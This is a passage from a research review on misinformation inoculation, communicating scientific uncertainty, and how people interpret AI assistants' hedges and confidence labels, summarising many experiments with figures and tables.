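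The game's developers, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, accepted that this could be a problem and helped test a remedy in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). Participants rated posts after playing, and half of them learned after each rating whether the post was real and which technique, if any, it used. A week later, all 191 participants rated the posts they had seen before the game.

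Players who received no feedback trusted misinformation 0.14 standard deviations less than before and trusted real news about as much as before. Compared with them, players who received feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03. This is a large improvement, but each test contained only three real news items, and participants' answers to them were not very consistent with one another. The feedback in this experiment also praised only extreme ratings, which may have taught people to use the ends of the scale.

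Leder and colleagues ran five more experiments, four of them with visitors to the games' own websites, and again found that feedback improved discernment. In the website experiments, most of the improvement came from better recognition of real news. They could not randomly assign the visitors, so people who played with feedback may have differed from those who played without it.

Van der Linden and other researchers then answered the criticism of inoculation as a whole. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general.

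This is much more evidence than the earlier critics had, and it gives good reason to think that inoculation does not usually cause blanket doubt. It does not show that every version of every game is harmless, or explain the results of the four Canadian teams. Feedback might account for part of the difference, since a game that shows players only tricks gives them no practice in recognising honest news. A few months before the larger analysis appeared, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, had concluded that it was not yet clear whether misinformation interventions in general improve people's judgement or only make them more sceptical. They had begun their own reanalysis, which then covered 13 experiments.

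### Teaching people what to trust

If lessons about falsehoods can make people too suspicious, lessons about reliable news might help more. *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust* (Altay, De Angelis and Hoes, 2024) tested this idea with 3,919 Americans.

The researchers wrote three sets of tips. The sceptical set told readers that some stories are intentionally false and that a story covered by only a few sources is probably exaggerated or wrong. The trusting set told them that most stories are reliable and that a story covered by several prominent outlets is more likely to be accurate. The mixed set contained both kinds of advice. All three told readers to look at the headline's tone, the source's reputation and the number of outlets covering the story. They differed mainly in whether readers were told to look for signs of falsehood, signs of reliability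 or both.

All three sets of tips improved discernment, both in what people believed and in what they were willing to share. The sceptical tips did this by making people accept and share less false news, and the trusting tips by making them accept and share more true news. The trusting tips also raised trust in traditional media. So tips can make people better at telling true from false while making them less doubtful overall.

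Altay and colleagues also varied how much of the news was true. They found that the sceptical and trusting tips worked best when half of it was true, and the mixed tips worked best when three-quarters of it was. Three-quarters was the most realistic proportion they tested, so they recommend teaching people to recognise both reliable and unreliable news.

Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026), in *Brief and Effective*, tested media literacy tips on a representative sample of adults in Slovakia, a highly polarised country. The tips made participants better at telling true news from fake news about COVID-19 and Russia's war in Ukraine. Hoes and colleagues had found no such improvement from tips in the United States or Poland, but their participants judged only five statements each, which makes a small improvement hard to detect.

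### Why the share of true claims matters

A warning that reduces belief in true and false claims by the same amount lowers the number of correct judgements when most claims are true, and leaves it unchanged when half are. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims are true, and a reader believes 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. The reader believes 63 true claims and rejects 6 false ones, so 69 judgements are correct. If a warning lowers those rates to 50% and 20%, the reader believes 45 true claims and rejects 8 false ones. Correct judgements fall to 53, because the warning prevents two mistakes about false claims but causes 18 about true ones.

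Let p be the share of claims that are true, a the fall in belief in true claims, and b the fall in belief in false ones. The share of correct judgements then changes by

(1 − p) × b − p × a

The warning helps only if b/a is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of claims that are true, a is the drop in belief in true claims, and b is the drop in belief in false ones. Belief in false claims must therefore fall more than three times as much as belief in true ones when 75% of claims are true, and more than nine times as much when 90% are true.

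The same calculation gives a rough idea of when the American messages in the experiment by Hoes and colleagues would do more good than harm. The standard fact-check lowered ratings of false claims by 0.352 points and of true claims by 0.106, so it would improve ratings on average only if fewer than about 77% of claims were true. The threshold is 67% for coverage with context and 53% for coverage of misinformation as a threat.

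These thresholds are uncertain because the experiment measured the effects on true claims imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval for the standard fact-check's effect ran from 0.01 to 0.20 points, which puts its threshold anywhere between 64% and 97%. The calculation also assumes that a one-point change matters equally for every claim. But all three estimated thresholds are well below the share of reliable news in most people's news diets, which Acerbi and colleagues put at around 95%.

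People who think misinformation is more common than it is will doubt too much, even if they reason well. Suppose that 95% of news is true and that sensational headlines are three times as common in false news as in true news. A reader who knows this and sees a sensational headline would lower the odds that it is true from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. A reader who believes that half of all news is false would start from even odds and end at 25%. Both readers reason correctly from the headline, but they start from different beliefs about the news as a whole. A warning that exaggerates how common misinformation is can therefore mislead people without containing a false statement about any particular story.

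### How far these results apply to assistants

Most of these experiments measured the effect of a single message or game, usually within minutes, but people may consult an assistant many times a week. If each caution left a little doubt, the effects might add up over months, but users might also stop noticing cautions they see all the time. The American effects disappeared after one week, which shows only that two posts did not change people for long.

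The messages also warned people about falsehoods told by somebody else. An assistant that says a higher minimum wage will "probably" cost some jobs is describing the limits of its own answer, and users may react quite differently. If its hedges follow the evidence on each question, they resemble fact-checks, because they give information about a particular claim. A standard disclaimer at the end of every answer is more like a general warning. The experiment by van der Meer and colleagues suggests that the disclaimer would cause more unnecessary doubt, but it involved news articles and no assistant.

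The researchers also chose statements they knew to be true or false, so they could count any loss of belief in a true statement as a mistake. But the effect of a particular minimum wage is contested, so a user who becomes less certain about it may now have a view that fits the evidence better.

Even the least favourable of the three American messages above would do slightly more good than harm if only half of the claims people bring to an assistant were true. Unlike the writer of a general warning, an assistant can also check a claim before it answers, so it can tell a user who doubts a true claim that the claim is true.

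## Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

In most experiments, people who read a scientist's or statistics office's admission of uncertainty trust the stated fact a little less, but trust the speaker about as much as before. Many experts and journalists fear that the public will see such an admission as a sign of incompetence.

A listener who learns that a number is rough should trust the number less. But if the listener also trusts the speaker less for being honest about it, the speaker has a reason to hide the uncertainty next time.

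### A range or a sentence

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate and read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

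Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 with no uncertainty mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. The pattern was much the same for all three topics.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) compared the same formats early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range from 10% to 34%, and others read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, used average daily deaths, either for the past week or forecast for the next.

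The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the figure. The first row pools the four online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Experiments | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with a sentence | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with a sentence |
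|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four online experiments, UK | −0.15 | −0.55 | – | −0.21 |
| COVID-19 hospital care, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | – | −0.09 |
| COVID-19 deaths, UK | – | −0.25 | – | – |

A range never significantly lowered trust in the source, and it lowered trust in the number so slightly that the effect was clear only when the researchers pooled thousands of answers. The effects on trust in the number also varied little between countries, although the range lowered that trust more in South Korea than elsewhere.

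Van der Bles and colleagues ran their fifth experiment with BBC News, randomly varying how a live article in October 2019 reported unemployment. Readers saw that it had risen to "3.9%", to "an estimated 3.9%" or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who chose to answer a short survey, those who had seen the range thought the figure less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the others did. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, a similar share had a university degree, and they already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for people who are suspicious of official figures.

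The word "estimated" did not reduce trust in any of the experiments, but it also did not make people think the number was less certain, so a speaker who relies on it keeps the audience's trust without conveying the uncertainty.

The range may have done better than the sentence because it gave readers more information, not because it used numbers. The unemployment range ran about 5% either side of the best figure, so readers could see that the figure was nearly right. Those who read "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess how far off it might be, and they rated the number as far more uncertain. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A sentence such as "the true figure is probably within 5% of this one" might do as well as a range, but neither team tested one.

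People also paid little attention to how large the uncertainty was. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes didn't significantly affect how uncertain people thought the number was. People trusted the number slightly more with the smallest uncertainty than with the original one, but the largest uncertainty made no significant difference to their trust. Stating a range therefore seems safe for the speaker, but many readers may need help to see whether it is wide or narrow.

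However, in an experiment by Kreps and Kriner (2020), cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. In the second study by Kerr and colleagues, a forecast with a very wide range (371 to 1,081 deaths per day) did not reduce trust in the people who produced it. The results may differ partly because the two experiments asked about trust in different people.

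### Doubt about the evidence itself

A range shows how far off a number may be only if the method behind it is sound. A study could estimate the effect of a minimum wage within a narrow range and still be wrong because it compared two regions that differed in other ways. Researchers call doubt about the number direct uncertainty, and doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it indirect uncertainty.

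Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, studied indirect uncertainty in three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK. Everyone read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die (8 in every 100 in the first experiment), and some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence.

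The third experiment compared all the labels. People who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information 0.31 standard deviations less than people who read nothing about quality, and were 0.28 standard deviations less willing to base decisions on it. People who read that the quality "could be high or could be low" reacted similarly. They were 0.29 less willing to use the information and trusted it 0.22 less. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, though the same sentence had significantly lowered trust by 0.36 in the second experiment. Calling the evidence high quality made no significant difference.

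People seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,140 Americans saw an infographic about whether eye protection prevents COVID-19. Those who read that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. Those who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence responded as if it were high.

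If a speaker doesn't mention that the evidence for a claim is weak, the audience will trust the claim more than it should. Some of the trust that a speaker loses by admitting weak evidence was therefore never deserved. But the admission can harm public health, because people may then ignore a cheap precaution that could work. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, which reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States, found that people were less likely to say they would wear glasses against COVID-19 when they read about the uncertainty. The researchers thought this reasonable, since people have less reason to do something when they are less sure that it helps.

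Schneider and colleagues asked about trust in the information, not in whoever provided it. Their experiments therefore don't show whether admitting to weak evidence makes a speaker seem more or less trustworthy.

### Why disagreement costs more than an error range

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, tried to explain why uncertainty harmed credibility in some studies and helped it in others. They collected 48 publications, covering 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, and sorted the messages into four kinds.

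| Kind of uncertainty | What a speaker might say | Main effects on belief, credibility and intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Between 7 and 15 cm", or "a 65% chance" | Positive or none |
| Deficient | "Much remains unknown" | Mixed |
| Scientific | "This is the best information now, but it may change" | Mixed, with few studies |
| Consensus | "Experts disagree about this" | Negative or none |

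Different questions involve different kinds of uncertainty. Whether vaccines cause autism involves little more than scientific uncertainty, since any finding could in principle change. The reason for a company takeover involves deficient uncertainty, because outsiders lack the documents. Estimates of a minimum wage's effect have an error range, and economists also disagree about the effect.

Gustafson and Rice offer three reasons why disagreement does the most damage. People seem to dislike conflict more than vagueness. They also tend to form a view by averaging what experts think, so a dissenter pulls the average away from the claim. Finally, disagreement is the only kind of uncertainty that gives the listener direct evidence against the claim, because it implies that a well-informed person rejects it, whereas an error range only shows the claim's limits.

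Much of this damage is to the claim rather than the speaker. Gustafson and Rice list 17 publications in which disagreement had negative effects, but their table records a fall in the credibility of the message or its source in only four. In most of the others, people came to think that scientists were less certain. That conclusion is right when scientists really do disagree, as economists do about the minimum wage, but it was wrong in the experiments on vaccines and climate change, where the message amounted to false balance.

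Their finding that error ranges do no harm is slightly overstated. They treated the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues as showing harm only from the verbal statement, but the pooled results also showed a small loss of trust in numbers with a range. They also counted statistically significant results instead of averaging effect sizes, and many of the studies were small.

Disagreement among experts doesn't always lower trust more than other reasons for doubt. In their experiments on the COVID-19 death rate, Schneider and colleagues told some people that the evidence was weak because experts disagreed, and others that it was weak because data were lacking. The two explanations lowered trust by almost exactly the same amount. A single sentence that mentions disagreement may lower trust less than an article in which two scientists contradict each other.

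Trust also depends on who raises the doubt. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist who did the research pointed out its limits, the students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy. When researchers repeated the experiment in shopping malls, participants rated only the journalist as more trustworthy.

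Gretton and Mastroianni recommend that experts present a united front when they genuinely agree, but note that this can backfire. In an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), stronger expert consensus raised support for an environmental policy among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among people who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion to them.

### What the newer meta-analyses found

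Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies that compared a speaker who communicated uncertainty with one who did not. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had found none individually. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws. One common flaw was that the comparison message differed between studies, with the speaker claiming to be certain in some and just not mentioning uncertainty in others.

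Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and examined each type separately. Disagreement and error ranges did not affect credibility, but they made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively. Epistemic uncertainty, meaning gaps in knowledge, slightly raised credibility (0.09). These average effects are all small, and they contradict the idea that disagreement is much worse than an error range.

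An average effect on trust near zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reports that, in early American research on environmental health risks, giving a range made the government seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

People's existing beliefs may explain part of the difference. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that mentioning uncertainty made people trust evidence and its source less when the evidence agreed with their beliefs, and more when it went against them. So a parent who suspects that vaccines cause autism might trust a health agency more if it admits that no study can exclude a very small effect, while a parent who is sure that vaccines are safe might trust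 it less. In a German survey during the pandemic, *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, admitting uncertainty likewise seemed to work especially well with people sceptical of the government's restrictions.

Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern with migration statistics. People who disliked immigration trusted the statistics less, whether or not the article mentioned uncertainty. But this is a weaker test of the same idea, because a person's opinion of immigration does not show whether the figure surprised them.

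### When the facts change

Most of these experiments measured trust minutes after a single message, before anyone could find out whether the speaker was right. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) measured trust both before and after people learned how the claim had turned out. Participants first read a government representative's announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One version gave a single figure with certainty, and the other gave a range and explained why the figure was uncertain. Later, everyone learned that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had suggested. Mentioning uncertainty did not lower trust at first, and after the bad news, trust in the representative fell less among people who had read the uncertain version.

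*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) found similar protection in an experiment with 800 people. A fictitious statement from a health authority denied any link between a new vaccine and heart muscle inflammation, and the evidence later changed. The authority kept more trust if it had expressed uncertainty at the start.

The benefit probably has limits. Kerr and colleagues ask what would happen if the true figure fell outside the stated range. A speaker who gave a narrow range and missed might look no better than one who gave a single number.

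Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when the same source admits uncertainty repeatedly, even though people often hear from the same doctor, newspaper or statistics office many times. Repeated admissions might teach people that the source is honest, or that it never knows anything.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes uncertainty hard to talk about. Most of the speakers were fictitious, so participants had no history with them and knew of no interests they might have, which can matter. In an experiment on the side effects of an acne medicine, which Gretton and Mastroianni describe, giving a range made the messenger less credible, but a local doctor who gave a fairly narrow range did not lose credibility, while a drug company did. Participants usually said what they would do and did not have to do it. Some topics, such as unemployment figures and tiger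 numbers, provoke few arguments, and even the more contested ones, such as migration, were reduced to a number that a statistician could put a range around, which nobody can do for the morality of euthanasia. Finally, every speaker was a person or an institution, and people may react differently to hedges from a chatbot.

### Can interested parties exploit stated doubt?

According to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (2020), some researchers think that openness about uncertainty may do more harm than good, partly because they worry that opponents will exploit it. Tobacco companies and opponents of climate policy spent years telling the public that the science was unsettled. On this view, a scientist who volunteers a doubt gives such campaigns something to quote, and the public would be better informed if scientists spoke more plainly.

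The danger depends on how the scientist expresses the uncertainty. The climate text in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues gave a warming of 0.85°C since 1880, with a range from 0.65 to 1.06. A campaigner who quotes that range has to concede that the planet has warmed, because even the lowest figure is above zero, while one who quotes "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" doesn't have to concede any warming. The numerical range, which reduced trust in speakers the least, is therefore also the hardest format to misuse.

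Statements about the quality of evidence are easier to exploit. An opponent can truthfully repeat that the evidence for a health measure is of low quality and leave out that this is common for such measures. Experiments by Schneider and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to raise doubts about the quality of the evidence, because people treated evidence of unknown quality much like evidence of low quality.

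But these campaigns mainly argue that experts disagree, and they can say that even if scientists stay silent about their uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice include two experiments on climate change in which claims of disagreement made people think scientists were less certain. In both, inoculating people against the claim beforehand could prevent the effect. Inoculation is a more direct defence than leaving error ranges out of reports.

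If officials hide their doubt and confidently announce a single figure that they later have to lower, critics can truthfully say they sounded too sure. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests that the public will also trust those officials less.

This evidence doesn't settle what happens in a real campaign, because in the experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and Schneider and their colleagues, people read the speaker's message without seeing a reply. A direct test would show one group an honest statement of uncertainty followed by a hostile quotation from it, show another group the same attack on a speaker who admitted no uncertainty, and compare how much each group trusted the speaker.

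## How do people read an assistant's expressions of doubt?

When an AI assistant hedges an answer, people rely on that answer less. But in most experiments they trusted the assistant too much to begin with, and some ways of signalling doubt hardly changed that.

The research on scientists and statistics offices mainly measured trust. Researchers who study assistants also measure reliance, meaning how readily a person adopts the assistant's answer. They call it overreliance when people adopt wrong answers and underreliance when people reject right ones.

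### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran one of the first large tests of how people read an AI's expressions of doubt. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from ones that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The AI was right on four of the eight questions. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was right.

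| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically insignificant effects in the same direction. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came on questions the AI had got wrong. Discernment, the share of the AI's right answers that people accepted minus the share of its wrong answers that they accepted, rose from 0.22 without hedges to 0.38 with first-person hedges. But people without AI gave the most correct answers, because the AI was wrong half the time and misled people more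 than it helped them.

The hedges were placed at random, so people could not use them to work out which answers to doubt. The improvement probably came from the hedges reminding people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

When the AI was right, people were three or four percentage points less accurate if it hedged its answer in the first person, and 12 points less accurate if it hedged impersonally. An assistant that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would avoid much of this loss of accuracy.

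First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with unhedged answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The researchers did not test this difference, so it may be due to chance. People who had seen the hedges also accepted correct unhedged answers at least as often as the comparison group did, which suggests they had not started to doubt everything the assistant said.

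Neither kind of hedge changed how competent and honest people thought the system was. In the experiments with human speakers, the speakers also mostly kept their audience's trust. But first-person hedges, unlike impersonal ones, made people less willing to use the system again, lowering the average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has a reason to prefer impersonal hedges, even though they protect users less.

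Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the system expressed uncertainty. Of those who had seen impersonal hedges, 52% said that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted, compared with 41% of those who had seen first-person hedges. The first-person group more often blamed the system's own limits (21%, compared with 7%). So if an assistant says "I'm not sure" whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, some users may conclude that a better assistant would know, even though economists disagree. A few participants gave more cynical explanations, such as that the system hedged to escape responsibility for mistakes or to seem thoughtful.

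### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and this internal confidence is often a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users. Across their main experiments, 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

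People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more reliable than they were. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

A second round of experiments varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. Each step down in stated confidence lowered people's own confidence in the answer. But people also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant says "I'm not sure" and then gives three paragraphs of fluent explanation,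 the explanation may therefore partly cancel the hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where it happened to match, such as when a reader saw "I am not sure" on an answer the model had low confidence in. In this subset, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a simulation from existing responses, nobody used an assistant whose hedges matched its confidence throughout. People who did might learn to take those hedges more seriously.

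But people's own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could sense that an answer was shaky but had no better one. The participants in the medical experiment could search the internet, which may be why hedges made them more accurate. A hedge helps someone decide well only if they can find a better answer or safely leave the question open.

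Wording that doesn't match a model's accuracy can also make people doubt it too much. In a user study reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), low or badly calibrated confidence made participants more likely to reject an AI's accurate suggestions. They found the AI more useful when its stated confidence was high, and also when it was well calibrated. An assistant could therefore get higher usefulness ratings by sounding sure, as well as by being honest about its limits.

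### How likely is "likely"?

Even a hedge that matches the model's confidence can mean different things to different readers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects older studies of the numbers people attach to words like "likely". In a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, "likely" meant 72% on average. In a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. If an assistant writes that a merger will "likely" fail, one reader within that range may think the chance of failure is only slightly better than even, while another may put the odds at almost 6 to 1.

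People interpret vaguer words less consistently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. So a "possible" seizure may sound more probable than a "possible" sore arm, even when both side effects are equally rare.

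*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), however, reports that people agree well enough on "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" for doctors and intelligence analysts to build standard scales from them. "Possible" is a doubtful member of that list because people's interpretations of it vary widely. The paper also cites evidence that language models interpret these words roughly as people do, but with a stronger tendency to assign a word a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they already treat as true. An assistant that paraphrases a scientist's "unlikely" could therefore change its strength before any user sees it.

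An assistant could give a percentage instead, but people who see the same number can still disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans about confidence indicators for chatbots. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

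These readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose an answer about a takeover contains ten statements and is labelled "85% confident". Someone who takes this as the chance that the whole answer is right might accept all ten statements with some caution. Someone who takes it as the share of statements that are accurate would expect one or two errors and might look for them. Someone who thinks the system has already checked everything would accept all ten without caution and wouldn't look for errors.

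### Hedges in other languages

How much doubt a hedge conveys also depends on how often people hear it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two smaller models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions in five languages and include in each answer a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin.

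They then recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. When the opening was confident, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

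To estimate the risk of overreliance, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident answers by the rate at which such answers were wrong. The estimates for GPT-4o were 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are predictions, since the two rates came from different questions and nobody in the second study saw a complete answer.

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed doubt, yet Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in everyday Japanese, and listeners may have learned to treat them as politeness. If the same thing happens with an assistant that hedges everything, its users will stop noticing its hedges, including those that matter, rather than become cynical. The study compared languages, though, and did not follow users as an assistant changed how often it hedged.

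People relied on plain answers such as "The answer is…" even more than on answers with a phrase expressing certainty. Readers treat an answer without a hedge as confident, so an assistant can sound sure without writing "definitely".

### Labels, percentages and sources

Developers can also signal doubt outside the text of the answer. Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which each of 5,151 American chatbot users saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw one of the following:

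- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- icons for the sources, with wording in the answer that suggested high or low confidence

Across the formats that stated a confidence level, people's average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones, still well above the midpoint. The effect was real but very small, and it did not differ significantly between formats. People were no better at spotting mistakes on their own. They rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day and put it in direct sunlight.

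The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer affected trust in the chatbot, but the answer's correctness shifted it by almost two standard deviations. Trust rose by about half a point when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong.

Admitting low confidence beforehand protected trust in the chatbot only slightly. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.41 points after a low-confidence signal and by 0.57 after a high-confidence one. Part of this difference may exist just because high confidence had created more trust at the start. The effect was in the same direction as in the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, but very small.

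The weak effects don't show that people would ignore confidence signals in an assistant they used every day. Each person saw a single answer to somebody else's question and had no chance to learn whether "low confidence" meant more mistakes. People might rely much more on a signal that had proved accurate 50 times.

### Too little doubt

Users know in general that assistants make mistakes. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, though many said this happened rarely. About 95% checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by looking online or reading the sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. But only 14 people said they always checked, and experiments suggest that people often forget their general caution when reading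 a particular answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

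The table shows how often people declined to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
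| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves. The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

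Having money at stake helped a little. People asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if a person is more than 50% sure. If the reported shares cover all six questions, people in the third experiment with money at stake lost an average of about 36 cents with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

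The participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and trusting an assistant is often sensible. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to an AI that is usually right. They also did not vary how the AI worded its answers, so their experiments can't show how many people would have said "I don't know" if the AI had said it first. But the experiments do show that having an answer available can end a person's doubt, and that an assistant which never admits it doesn't know may leave its users unable to recognise their own ignorance.

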